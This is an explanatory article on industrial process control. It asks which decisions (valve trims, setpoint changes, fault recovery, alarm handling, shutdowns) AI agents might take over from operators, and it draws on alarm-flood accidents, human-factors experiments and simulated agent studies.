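# AI agents and human operators in industrial control: who should take the decisions

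## How is a factory controlled, and what would an AI agent decide?

Industrial control uses instruments, computers and powered equipment to keep a physical process, such as a chemical reactor, a paper machine or a bottling line, within the conditions its engineers chose. Fixed control programs do most of the moment-to-moment work. Operators watch the plant from a control room or on the line and handle much of what the programs do not cover, such as answering alarms, changing targets, starting spare equipment and sometimes stopping production. An AI agent is software that reads plant data, chooses an action and can carry it out without a person approving each step. Researchers have begun to test such agents on parts of the operators' work.

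In a simple example, liquid enters a tank through an inlet valve, and a pump draws it out for the next stage of production. A sensor measures the level. If the level rises too high, the tank overflows, and if it falls too low, the pump runs dry and may break.

### From the sensor to the valve

NIST, the US standards institute, describes the basic unit of industrial control as a loop of sensor, controller and actuator. An actuator, such as a valve, motor or switch, physically acts on the process. In the example, the level sensor sends its reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that runs machine and process logic. The PLC compares the reading with the setpoint, the level it has to hold, and sends the inlet valve a new position. The valve moves, the level changes, and the next reading starts the cycle again.

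The PLC also sends the reading to the distributed control system (DCS), the plant-wide system through which operators see and adjust the process. The level appears on the operator's screen, which engineers call a human-machine interface. An operator who wants a fuller tank types in a new setpoint, and the DCS sends it to the PLC, whose program then moves the valve. The operator can also switch the loop to manual and set the valve opening directly. Small installations may have no DCS. NIST notes that a PLC running an assembly line often has no central server or operator screen, and so works with very little human involvement.

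Most controllers calculate the valve opening with a formula known as PID, for proportional, integral and derivative. IEEE Control Systems Society (2019) reported that PID loops still dominate process control, because they work reasonably well in most applications, need no model of the process and are fairly easy to tune. Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, built a simulated acetone plant whose eight control loops use the first two terms:

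opening = b + K × e + I

Here e is the error (setpoint minus reading), b is the valve opening for normal running, K is the gain, which sets how strongly the controller reacts, and I is a running total of past errors. Suppose the setpoint is 50% full and the reading is 46%. With b at 40% and K at 2, the proportional term adds 8 points and the valve opens to 48%. If the pump is drawing more than usual, that may not be enough, and the level could settle permanently below the setpoint. The integral term, I, prevents this. It grows by (K/T) × e × Δt in each interval Δt, where T is a time that the engineer sets. With T at 200 seconds, an error that stays at 4 points adds 0.04 points every second, so after 100 seconds the valve is 52% open. The derivative term, where engineers use it, responds to how fast the error is changing and eases the valve back before the level overshoots.

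The formula does not model causes. If the inlet valve jams half shut, the controller raises its command to 100% but the level keeps falling, and somebody has to work out that the valve has jammed.

### Setpoints that software already changes

Many plants have a layer of advanced process control above the single loops to coordinate several of them. In its simplest form, one loop supplies the setpoint of another. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) gives the example of a reactor inside a heating jacket, where an outer loop controls the reactor's temperature by adjusting the setpoint of an inner loop that controls the jacket's temperature.

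Model predictive control is a more elaborate method. A computer model predicts how the plant will respond over a coming period, and an optimiser finds the series of moves that best tracks the target within the plant's limits. The controller applies the first move, then repeats the calculation with fresh measurements. Himmel, Matschek and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes*, place this method between the PID loops and a still slower layer, real-time optimisation, which picks the most profitable operating point every few hours or days. Skogestad (2023), in *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements*, disputes that model predictive control can solve every control problem. He argues that engineers can handle complex processes with much less information about the plant by using simple blocks, such as linked loops, fixed ratios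 between flows and selectors that choose between competing signals.

Software that changes setpoints without anyone approving each change is therefore decades old, but it is far from universal. According to *Supervisory control*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), refineries and petrochemical plants use model predictive control, but it is much less common elsewhere than people expected when it took off around 1990. The slides also report that real-time optimisation is rare and manual control is still common. They give no percentages, but they suggest that in many plants an agent that changed setpoints would take over work from a person rather than an older program.

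### Alarms, interlocks and the safety system

An alarm alerts the operator when a reading passes a limit. The tank might have a high-level alarm that comes on at 80% and clears only below 78%, so that it does not keep switching on and off when the level hovers around the limit. The 22 alarms in Vyas and Mercangöz's simulated plant work this way. Acknowledging an alarm does not change the process. A single fault can set off several alarms at once, and in an alarm flood they arrive faster than an operator can deal with them.

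An interlock is a fixed rule that blocks or forces an action when a condition is met. On the tank, one interlock stops the pump whenever the level drops below 10%, whatever the operator or the control loop has requested.

A safety instrumented system goes further. It would give the tank a second level sensor, a separate logic unit and a separate shut-off valve on the inlet, which closes when the level reaches 95%. Its purpose, according to NIST, is to bring the process to a safe state once it passes predetermined limits. Designers often keep the system independent of ordinary control so that a failure in one does not disable the other, though some newer products combine the two and let them exchange data.

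Vyas and Mercangöz's simulated plant shows the benefit of separating the safety system from ordinary control. One of their test faults makes a pressure sensor read 1.2 bar too low, which misleads the ordinary control loop. The safety logic still acts at the right limit because it uses the simulator's true pressure, which is more accurate than any real sensor's reading. As conditions worsen, an alarm comes first, then an interlock, then a plant stop. Operators or agents may choose a setpoint between 40 and 60 kilomoles for the reactor's liquid, and at 72 the safety system cuts off feed and heating. Its commands override all others, but they cannot overcome equipment faults. If a fault limits a vent valve to 20% of its opening, the safety system cannot open it further.

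These layers run at different speeds. A PLC or a safety controller typically repeats its program within milliseconds, while the valve it commands takes seconds to move. According to Himmel and colleagues, the PID layer as a whole responds in seconds. Advanced control usually recalculates every few seconds to every few minutes. A person needs minutes to read several screens, find a cause and choose a remedy. Language models are too slow for the loops underneath, but they could work within those minutes.

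### The Purdue model

Engineers divide industrial control into layers in several ways. *Understand Advanced Process Control* (2016), from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), describes four, from field devices up to production control. The Purdue model, developed in the 1990s by Theodore J. Williams and a consortium of companies and Purdue University, also covers the company's offices. The American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, used this model in joint guidance with seven partner agencies to sort the established and potential uses of AI in critical infrastructure.

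| Level | In the tank example | Uses of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Level sensor, valve, pump | Source of data for training models |
| 1: local controllers | PLC | Small pre-trained models in some newer controllers, for example to detect anomalies or maintain a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | DCS, operator's screen | Predictive models that find early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
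| 3: site-wide supervision | Archive of past readings, production management | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business and enterprise networks | Orders, stock, accounts | Language models and agents for office workflows, combined analysis of plant and business data |

The agencies say that predictive models are typical of levels 0 to 3 and language models of levels 4 and 5. At those higher levels, language models may work on data exported from the plant. A setpoint change belongs at level 2, so an agent that uses a language model to change a setpoint is using it at least two levels closer to the equipment than the agencies' table shows.

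Industry reports agree that few companies have gone that far. Krans and Idzikowski, who work for a firm that builds control systems, say in *Agentic AI in OT* (2026) that most industrial agents are at an early stage of monitoring and notification. In their typical case, an agent notices that a machine's failures correlate with the number of cycles it has run rather than the time that has passed, and suggests a new maintenance schedule, which a person accepts or rejects. TechTarget, a trade publication, also describes agents that coordinate work orders, spare parts and technicians more than they control equipment. Neither article counts installations, so both offer informed impressions of the market.

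### Three kinds of industrial AI

"Industrial AI" covers at least three technologies that have little in common in how they act on a plant.

A predictive model learns patterns from past data and uses them to estimate what is about to happen. On the tank, it might use the pump's vibration and motor current to warn that a bearing will probably fail within a month. The model does not control any equipment, so its missed warnings and false alarms affect the plant only through what people do or fail to do as a result.

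A reinforcement-learning controller learns by trial and error, usually on a simulator because errors on real equipment would be expensive. The program tries many valve movements on a simulated tank and receives a numerical reward for each, such as a high score for a steady level or a penalty for an overflow. Training produces a policy, a function that takes the current readings and returns an action. A small trained policy can run fast enough to replace a PID loop, or it can supply setpoints to one. It is weak in conditions that the simulator never included, and it is difficult to inspect. Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, points out that the evidence for such a controller lies in the policy's numerical weights, which engineers can audit only after the fact, if at all.

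A language-model agent uses a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, to plan in words and call other programs as tools. Vyas and Mercangöz's agent follows a fixed sequence. Statistical monitoring detects that the plant has left its normal pattern, a diagnosis step proposes possible faults, and a search of the plant's equipment database finds the related parts and remedies. The language model then writes a plan, such as starting the standby pump, and a validator, a check outside the agent, can accept or reject it before anything reaches the simulated plant. Unlike a trained policy, this agent can use procedures and equipment descriptions written for people, and it gives a reason for each proposal. The reason helps a reviewer, but it is more text from the same model and does not prove that the action is right.

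Language models are slow, which limits them to the slower decisions. Rosenthal's model proposes new purity targets for a simulated distillation column every five minutes and does not operate the actuators. He argues that intervals of five to fifteen minutes leave enough time for the model to run. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026) also uses a simulation, in which decisions are at least 15 minutes apart and each takes effect after a three-minute delay. Vyas and Mercangöz stopped the simulated clock while their model ran. A real tank would keep filling during that time, so their results provide little evidence about whether the agent would be quick enough.

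### Open loop, closed loop and human in the loop

Each of these technologies can be connected to the plant in closed loop or open loop. In closed loop, its output goes straight to the equipment or to the controller below it. In open loop, a person enters or approves the output first. NIST uses "open loop" in an older engineering sense, for equipment that runs on established settings without feedback.

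In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, a person takes part in the decision before it takes effect. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend this especially for critical operations, and warn that when AI influences control directly, problems can escalate before operators notice them. A language model's proposal to "lower the setpoint to 45%" is advice if an operator must approve it on a screen first, and control if it goes directly to the PLC. Approval protects the plant only if the operator has enough time and information to reject a bad proposal.

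### The decisions in dispute

Five decisions on the tank, and their counterparts in a full-sized plant, are the ones an agent might take.

- Trimming a valve is work for seconds, and a PID loop normally does it. Alhazmi and Rosenthal both bar their language models from it. A reinforcement-learning controller could take it over.
- Changing a setpoint falls to an operator or, where a plant has it, to advanced control. The language-model agents in all three simulations may do this within limits.
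- Recovering from a fault means finding the cause and choosing a remedy, such as starting a standby pump or cutting production. Alhazmi writes that control-room operators still handle most such situations in continuous chemical plants once ordinary control no longer copes.
- Silencing an alarm leaves the level in the tank exactly where it was, but it may remove the one signal that would have made a person look.
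- Stopping the plant is automatic when the safety system reaches its limits, and an operator can order it earlier. Alhazmi's agent may also order a controlled shutdown. Preventing a stop is a different power, and Vyas and Mercangöz withhold it: their agent cannot change the trip limits or bypass the safety logic.

A wrong valve movement may be corrected at the next reading, but an unnecessary shutdown loses production, and failing to shut down when necessary can kill people. Which of these decisions, if any, should an agent take over from the people and fixed programs that make them now?

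## Why can operators not keep up with the data?

The usual argument for giving an agent some of these decisions is that a plant produces more data than its operators can follow. Engineers have counted alarms more carefully than any other part of that data, and the 1994 explosion at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, was a strong reason to do so.

### Milford Haven

On the morning of Sunday 24 July, lightning started a fire in the unit that distilled crude oil, according to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary from Britain's workplace safety regulator. Staff shut down every unit that morning except the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products such as petrol. In the cracker, a valve at the outlet of one vessel had stuck shut, but the control system showed it as open. Pumps kept feeding flammable liquid into the vessel.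 Once the vessel was full, the liquid could leave only through the pressure relief system, into the pipes that carry waste gas to the flare.

A drum in front of the flare catches stray liquid. Years earlier, the refinery had replaced the drum's fast automatic pump-out with a slow recycling system to save reprocessing costs (Marsh, 2020, *Flare Knockout Drum Outlet Line Rupture*). The drum overfilled, liquid entered an outlet pipe designed for gas, and a corroded elbow broke. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, about five hours after the storm first disrupted the plant. The accident injured 26 people but killed nobody, because few people were on site on a Sunday afternoon.

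The operators did not notice the drum filling. For several of those hours, alarms came at an estimated rate of one every two to three seconds, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*. In the last 11 minutes the two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms, one every 2.4 seconds. The control system held 2,040 alarms and displayed 87% of them as high priority, according to HSE's full report of 1997, though many only gave information.

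Fewer alarms would not have fixed every problem. HSE also lists screens that gave no overview of the process and attempts to keep the cracker running when it should have been shut down.

### How many alarms can one person handle?

EEMUA, an association of companies that own and run industrial plant, first published its alarm guide, EEMUA 191, in 1999. Plant & Works Engineering's *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (2024) reported the release of a fourth edition. The American standard ISA-18.2 and the international standard IEC 62682 also cover alarm systems. ABB's *Alarm Management* (2021), a set of slides from a maker of control systems, compares the limits in EEMUA 191 and IEC 62682. In normal running, an operator should get an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes under EEMUA 191, and no more than one under IEC 62682. Under both, there should be fewer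 than ten in the first ten minutes after an upset. IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, reproduces a definition in which an alarm flood starts when the rate rises above ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when it drops below five.

These numbers come largely from the practical experience of the companies on the committees, according to the trade magazine *Chemical Engineering*. Some research also supports the upset limit. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (Reising and Montgomery, 2005) describes a study that used video of operators handling upsets on realistic training simulators. The operators took about 49 seconds on average to deal with an alarm. Earlier work on mental workload suggests that people should not be busy for more than 80% of the time available, which would allow one alarm every 61 seconds (49 divided by 0.8), or about ten in ten minutes.

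The two operators at Milford Haven had 11 minutes to deal with the last 275 alarms, a rate of 250 every ten minutes. At 49 seconds each, those alarms would have taken almost four hours of work, or nearly two hours per operator. EEMUA 191 calls more than 100 alarms in ten minutes after an upset "definitely excessive" and predicts that operators will give up on the alarm system at that point.

### Why alarms come in floods

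Suppose the inlet valve on the tank from the previous section jams shut. The falling level sets off a low-level alarm. At 10% the interlock stops the pump, which sets off a pump alarm. The next stage of production then loses its feed, so its flow alarm sounds, followed by temperature and pressure alarms as the equipment there runs dry. Each alarm is correct, and all of them have the same cause. Vyas and Mercangöz expect their agent to face the same pattern, with the added difficulty that the ordinary controllers may already have pushed their valves to the limit to compensate.

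The number of configured alarms has also grown. ABB explains that until the 1970s, operators worked at panels where each alarm took up space and needed its own engineering, so somebody had to justify it. Now an engineer can add an alarm with a mouse click. *State-of-the-Art Alarm Management at Refinery Sites* (2024), a paper at a process safety congress, likewise blames alarm floods on alarms that engineers configured at minimal cost without asking whether anyone needed them. Process Engineering's *Managing alarms to eliminate overload* (2002) argues that the safety culture that followed the 1974 Flixborough disaster, an explosion at an English chemical works, also helped to overload the operators at Milford Haven. Adding an alarm is an easy answer to any newly discovered hazard. EEMUA's *Avoiding the high risk of alarm floods* warns that the volume of alarms eventually causes failures itself.

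### Alarm rates in working plants

*Managing the unexpected* (2025) reports that data on how operators respond to alarms are hard to obtain from process plants. It adds that one gas producer had kept such data, but recorded them in a way that made it difficult to extract anything about behaviour. Most published figures therefore come from companies that sell or buy alarm software, or from accident investigations.

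Reising and Montgomery collected 90 monthly records from 37 operator consoles, mainly at North American refineries and petrochemical plants, in the early 2000s. The average was 2.3 alarms in ten minutes, and about a third of the consoles met EEMUA's limit for normal running. Rates were much higher during upsets. All but two consoles went above 20 alarms in ten minutes at least once, and 24 went above 100. The two exceptions may have had no serious upset in that time. Actual alarm rates were probably higher than these records show, because the companies had data more readily available from their better consoles.

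Newer figures come from vendors of control systems. ABB wrote in 2021 that most of the alarm systems it saw were "Reactive at best and often Overloaded". Emerson (2026) reports that Romania's largest refinery had been producing more than two million alarms a month in normal operation. That is over 460 every ten minutes, though Emerson does not state how many operators shared them.

The most detailed recent record comes from a fatal fire in Ohio. U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) gives the alarm rates for a console that one operator normally ran:

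| Period in 2022 | Alarms per hour | Ten-minute periods with more than 10 alarms |
|---|---|---|
| January | 4.85 | 0.18% |
| July (start-up after an outage) | 31.17 | 13.13% |
| 19 September | 9.46 | 0.69% |
| 20 September (day of the fire) | 254.50 | 68.75% |

January's rate equals 0.8 alarms per ten minutes, which meets even EEMUA's limit. ISA-18.2 recommends that an alarm system be in flood less than 1% of the time, measured over at least 30 days. That allows about seven hours a month, so a plant could meet the target even if an operator spent most of a shift in continuous flood. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board has asked the standard's publisher to add limits for individual floods.

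On 20 September a leak and an emergency shutdown in one unit disturbed others, and the flood of alarms began at about 7 a.m. At 5:41 p.m., with a drum in the crude oil unit overfilling, an operator opened a valve to send the excess naphtha, a light and very flammable liquid, to a tower in another unit. The tower filled in about 14 minutes. At some point an operator temporarily hid the tower's two high-level alarms from the screen, which the system allowed. By 6:09 naphtha was overflowing into a drum on the refinery's fuel gas line, and at 6:10 the drum's high-level alarm sounded, marked in colour as high priority. The console then received 55 alarms before the operator radioed colleagues outside at 6:17. Naphtha reached the first furnace at 6:20. Two workers, brothers, drained the drum onto the ground, possibly believing that it held a mostly watery solution. The naphtha ignited at 6:46 and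 killed them both.

The Board counted 3,712 alarms in the 12 hours before the fire and concluded that they had delayed and confused the operators. One operator told investigators he saw the situation as a "normal upset". The Board thinks stopping the unit earlier would probably have let the staff cope with the alarms so, as at Milford Haven, the most important decision may have been when to stop.

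### When the right reading is missing

The operators at Toledo had too many alarms and too little information. The drum was nearly 15 feet tall, but its level instruments covered only the bottom six feet, so they could not show it overflowing. One instrument, calibrated for a heavier liquid, stopped at about 67% and never reached its upper alarm limit.

Operators at BP's Texas City refinery also lacked information they needed, though they did not face a flood of other data. On 23 March 2005 they were restarting a unit and pumped liquid into a distillation tower for about three hours while the outlet stayed closed. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's 2007 report found that the level instrument, which covered only the bottom of the tower, showed less than 10 feet and falling when the real level was about 158 feet. A separate high-level alarm failed to sound. One screen showed the flow into the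 tower and another the flow out, but neither showed the difference. The tower overflowed and the vapour exploded, killing 15 workers and injuring 180 other people, according to the Board.

The operators in that control room lacked a material balance, which is the liquid that has gone in minus the liquid that has come out. The Board recommended a display that shows it. Counting alarms would not have revealed anything wrong in that control room. Seventeen years later, the Board found that the same kind of display could have shown the operators at Toledo where the overflow was coming from. Even at Milford Haven, the most useful fact would have been that one valve was shut.

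### Long quiet hours

A console that meets the limits presents a different difficulty. Its operator may watch steady readings for hours, and people are bad at this.

The classic experiment dates from the 1940s, when the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed faint signals late in a watch. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth published it in 1948 as *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search*. For two hours, people watched a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps, one each second. Twelve times in each half hour, at irregular intervals, it jumped two steps at once, and they had to press a key. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each later half hour.

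Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied process operators, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate what they can and leave a person to watch for rare failures, which people do poorly. An alarm can detect these failures instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm itself fails, as one did at Texas City.

It is uncertain how far the laboratory result applies to a control room. Mackworth's task was monotonous, whereas an operator can talk to colleagues, call up other screens and ask someone to check a pump. Peter Hancock's *In search of vigilance* (2013) argues that the decline is partly caused by the tedious tasks experimenters give people. But Mackworth's volunteers had four signals every ten minutes, several times more than a well-run alarm system gives an operator in steady conditions, and a slow drift inside the alarm limits triggers no alarm.

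Software has an advantage here because it can watch continuously without tiring. A predictive model that only raises warnings would be enough. An agent that also made routine adjustments would leave the operator with even less to do between failures, and people tend to check automation less carefully the more reliable it seems.

### Remedies that need no AI

In alarm rationalisation, reviewers go through a plant's alarms one by one and keep only those that require the operator to act. "Pump stopped" does not count as an alarm if someone stopped the pump on purpose. For each alarm they keep, the reviewers record its purpose and the required response, and set its priority by how serious the consequences are and how much time is available. In ABB's scheme about 80% of alarms have the lowest priority and very few the highest, nearly the reverse of the distribution at Milford Haven. HSE's *Why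 is alarm management an issue?* adds that operators must have enough time to carry out the response before the situation gets worse.

The reported reductions are large. At one site that Reising and Montgomery describe, rationalisation followed by a monthly review of the most frequent alarms cut the average alarm rate to about 6% of its starting level in under four years, even though the site had added new alarms. A second site still had high rates after ten years of rationalisation, but cut them by about 75% in six months once it began to track and fix the worst alarms routinely. ABB reports that an Egyptian gas plant went from 400 alarms in ten minutes to 8, and from 25 shutdowns a year to 6. Emerson reports that the Romanian refinery came down to under 50,000 alarms a month and says that this meets EEMUA's guidelines. At that rate, about a dozen operators would have to share the alarms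 equally for each to stay within the limit of one alarm in ten minutes. Companies chose to publish these successes, and none of the cases had a control group, but reductions of this size are hard to attribute to chance.

Most of them, however, concern steady running, and the second site still had high alarm rates after major upsets. For upsets, engineers recommend suppression by plant state, in which fixed logic hides alarms that are irrelevant in the current conditions. When a compressor trips, for example, its low-flow and low-pressure alarms add no information, and the system can replace the group with one message. The logic must never hide an alarm that could still warn of danger, so somebody has to work out each case in advance. Published results for this method are hard to find. Toledo already used some suppression of this kind before the fire. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board confirmed,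 when it closed its recommendation, that Toledo's owner has since adopted EEMUA's upset limits and reviews the causes of each serious alarm flood.

The Board also concluded that Toledo should have made more use of two simpler tools, a deadband (such as the gap between 80% and 78% on the tank's high-level alarm) and a short delay before an alarm sounds or clears. Both reduce repeat alarms when a reading hovers around a limit. In the 75 minutes before the fire, 203 different alarms sounded 765 times, and six of them made up 47% of the total. Cutting repeats would have helped a good deal, but even if each of the 203 had sounded only once, the operators would still have received 27 alarms every ten minutes, which EEMUA 191 rates as hard to cope with.

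Better displays can give operators some of the information they lack. Lee and Olsen (2025), in *Operator performance advances enable safer operations*, point out that many plants still use screens designed years or decades ago. A table in PTQ (2025), a refining magazine, reports a study by Nova Chemicals and the ASM Consortium, an industry group on abnormal situations. Operators detected problems before any alarm 10% of the time with traditional screens and 48% of the time with improved ones. Their success rate in handling the problems rose from 70% to 96%, and the average time fell from 18.1 minutes to 10.6. Even the shorter time is about as long as naphtha took to get from the drum to the first furnace at Toledo.

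Where time is that short, an automatic shut-off is better. Toledo's safeguards against the overflow relied on relief valves and on an operator responding to an alarm. Nothing automatically stopped the flow into the tower or the drum. The tank's safety system closes the inlet at 95%, even if no one knows why the level is rising.

A plant that has tried none of this has little basis for claiming that its operators need AI. A large upset is harder to handle, because dozens of alarms are genuine and somebody has to find their common cause in minutes. At Toledo, the most frequent alarm was for high flow from the overflowing unit to the fuel gas drum. It pointed to the source, but the Board found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it. Software that connected this alarm with the open valve could have been valuable, but it would have had to work with a level reading stuck at 67%,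 and an operator receiving an alarm every nine seconds would have had to find time to read its advice.

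## Does AI advice help operators who keep the decision?

An AI system can filter alarms, predict faults and recommend actions while an operator still makes the decisions. Some companies use this as a step towards closed-loop control. ENEOS in Japan, for example, had people review its AI's proposals first. The advice is useful if it helps operators act sooner or better. It can also do harm if operators follow bad advice or gradually lose the ability to manage without it.

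### The formaldehyde experiment

*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) describes a control-room experiment on a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. Two groups used the same screens, which showed the process, an alarm list and written procedures. One group also had a box with AI suggestions. The paper reports 47 participants, but its groups of 23 without AI and 25 with it add up to 48. Most were students, so the results apply more to novices than to experienced operators.

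Each participant faced three faults, in runs of 15 to 18 minutes:

1. The automatic pressure control on the methanol tank fails, and the operator has to set the flow of nitrogen into the tank by hand.
2. The main nitrogen supply fails. The operator has to switch to a backup, which starts slowly, and reduce the pump's power in the meantime so that the tank pressure does not fall too far.
3. A cooling fault sets off an alarm flood. Nobody can repair it from the control room, so the operator has to keep the reactor from overheating while a colleague fixes the equipment on site.

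In *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) generated the advice with an influence diagram, a model that links faults, actions and consequences by their probabilities, rather than with a language model. They built the diagram largely from the physical equations of the process, and it predicted the next ten minutes in one-minute steps. For each possible action, it multiplied the cost of every outcome by its probability and added up the results. For example, if leaving a valve on automatic carries a 2% chance of a $1 million accident and setting it by hand cuts the chance to 0.1%, the expected losses are $20,000 and $1,000, so the model recommends manual control.

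The influence diagram could only recommend a range, such as a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres per hour. A reinforcement-learning program then picked an exact value, in this case 5.6. If that value fell outside the range, the operator saw only the range. The suggestion box also named the fault, often before the first alarm.

Mietkiewicz and colleagues measured how long participants took to make their first corrective move, and rated their overall performance mainly by how quickly they recovered the plant:

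| Fault | First move without AI | First move with AI | Overall performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pressure control | 276 seconds | 107 seconds | Better with AI |
| 2. Nitrogen supply | 267 seconds | 63 seconds | Better with AI |
| 3. Cooling, with alarm flood | 190 seconds | 117 seconds (difference not statistically significant) | No significant difference |

The gains on the first two faults are large, but an early warning without any recommendation might have produced part of them. Timing started when the fault began, and participants with AI could learn of the fault before the alarm.

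### Less frustration, less awareness

After each run, participants rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire. Those with AI reported less frustration, but their scores for mental demand, time pressure, effort and the overall index did not differ significantly from the other group's. The evidence for both papers' claim that the AI reduced workload is therefore weak. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators*, also report that pupils were 5% to 9% smaller in the AI group. They interpret this as lower mental load, but smaller pupils can also mean that people are less engaged. Heart rate, skin temperature and skin conductance did not differ significantly between the groups.

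That second reading fits the results for situation awareness, which means knowing what the plant is doing and is likely to do next. The researchers interrupted each run with questions about the plant, and the AI group scored significantly lower. But on a questionnaire afterwards, the two groups rated their own awareness about equally. People who rely on advice may therefore not notice how much less they understand. Abbas and colleagues write in their abstract that awareness rose with AI, but in their results and discussion they write that it fell. Mietkiewicz and colleagues' statistical tests support the finding that it fell.

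Within the AI group, participants who followed the suggestions most closely tended to have better awareness and performance, though they also reported a higher workload. This is only a correlation, and more capable participants may have been better at both following the advice and understanding the plant.

Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's suggestions as the best possible response and measured human error as the distance from them. The experiment therefore shows how people perform with good advice, but not whether they would have noticed bad advice.

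### Little extra help in a flood

*Managing the unexpected* analyses the larger experiment that the two groups belonged to, which had 92 people in four groups. The first group had unsorted alarms and procedures on paper. The second had alarms sorted by priority, the third also had procedures on screen, and the fourth had the AI as well. In the alarm flood, sorting the alarms significantly reduced the number of participants who let the reactor get too hot. Adding the AI to sorted alarms and on-screen procedures did not significantly reduce that number further.

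A plant with unsorted alarms should probably start by sorting them. But the AI's users already had sorted alarms, which left the AI less to improve. With just over 20 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect.

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* that some participants did not notice the AI's suggestions at first, and others skipped crucial steps while using them. Many preferred the on-screen procedures. Some who tried to follow both thought they conflicted and stopped using the AI. During the flood of alarms, a supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm and ignore the rest, but none managed to. Better advice may not help an operator much if they cannot stop attending to the other alarms.

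Some participants turned to the AI only when they had no time to read a full procedure. Mietkiewicz and colleagues recommend that operators use AI advice under time pressure and ordinary procedures when they have time to think. Their results give this recommendation limited support, since the clear benefits came in the two simpler scenarios and not in the flood, where time was shortest.

An earlier nuclear study had more favourable results. According to Abbas and colleagues, Hsieh and colleagues (2012) tested a system that helped 32 graduate students find the right procedure for an abnormal event. Errors and decision times each fell by 25%, and the students reported less mental work. The nuclear study did not measure situation awareness, so it may have missed the harm seen in the formaldehyde experiment.

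Evidence on language-model assistants is thinner. *Intelligent Manufacturing Support* (2025) describes an assistant that answers questions about equipment manuals. Three staff members at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States rated its answers to six prompts, with no comparison group. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly flagged impossible readings on a test rig, such as negative flow rates. The paper also says the assistant reduces operators' mental load, but its case study evaluated the model's answers, not operators' use of them.

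### Twelve minutes' warning at Port Arthur

TotalEnergies' Port Arthur refinery in Texas has tried a narrower kind of advice. Its delayed coker heats heavy oil until it breaks down into lighter products and solid coke. Dips in steam pressure sometimes tripped a compressor and shut the coker down. Operators could prevent this by switching off less important equipment that used steam, but they rarely had enough time.

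Honeywell, which makes control systems, supplied software to predict the dips. Control Global's *Honeywell’s predictive AI proves itself at TotalEnergies* (2025) reports that the software predicted five dips, on average 12 minutes ahead, against a target of 10 to 15 minutes. TotalEnergies counts the 12 minutes back from an "alarm incident", so they measure how far the prediction came before the ordinary alarm. An experienced operator watching the trend might have seen trouble coming before the alarm, which would make the real gain smaller.

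Other accounts give different figures. Ford's Honeywell article, *Industrial AI Is Ready for More Authority* (2026), says "up to 10 minutes". That cannot describe the same five warnings if their average was 12 minutes. Oil & Gas Journal's *TotalEnergies Port Arthur complex expands use of AI-assisted technology* (2025) gives up to 12 minutes. None of these sources states how many dips the software missed, how many warnings were false or how often the unit shut down before and after the trial.

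The result is still useful, because twelve minutes' warning is enough to switch off equipment and the operators had a specific action to take. TotalEnergies would like 15 to 25 minutes and wants to add weather data to the predictions. The project also tested a warning for spalling, in which steam blasts coke out of the heater's tubes, but only one such event occurred.

### Why most warnings of a rare fault can be false

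The missing count of false warnings matters because even an accurate predictor can be wrong most of the times it gives a warning. Suppose a model checks a pump every ten minutes for a fault that occurs once in 30 days. That makes 4,320 checks, one of which should lead to a warning. The model detects 90% of real faults and gives a false warning in only 1% of the other checks. The probability that a warning is true is:

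P(fault | warning) = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of checks with a real fault (1/4,320), d is the detection rate (0.9) and f is the false-warning rate (0.01). With these values, about 2% of warnings are true. In a typical month the model gives about 43 false warnings and has a 90% chance of giving one true warning.

One such model adds only one or two warnings a day, but a plant may use many models. Fifty models would produce a false warning every 20 minutes on average, or 0.5 in ten minutes. The console at Toledo averaged 0.8 alarms in ten minutes during a quiet month. The fifty models would have raised that average to 1.3, above EEMUA's limit of one.

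Engineers can set the model to warn less readily. If this lowers f to 0.01% and the detection rate to 60%, about 58% of warnings are true, but the model misses four faults in ten. The example is somewhat pessimistic, because false warnings tend to come in runs that software can merge into one. Warnings about slow faults, such as a worn bearing, can go to the maintenance planner instead of the control room.

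False warnings also affect how people respond to true ones. In a 1995 experiment by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, most people's response rate roughly matched the share of alarms that were genuine. An operator who had learned that 2% of warnings were true would probably ignore a true one.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Writing about conventional control in 1983, Bainbridge made her point about watching for rare failures as part of a broader case against relying on the operator. Designers who consider people unreliable try to replace them, but the operator still has to do whatever the designers could not automate and take over when the automation fails.

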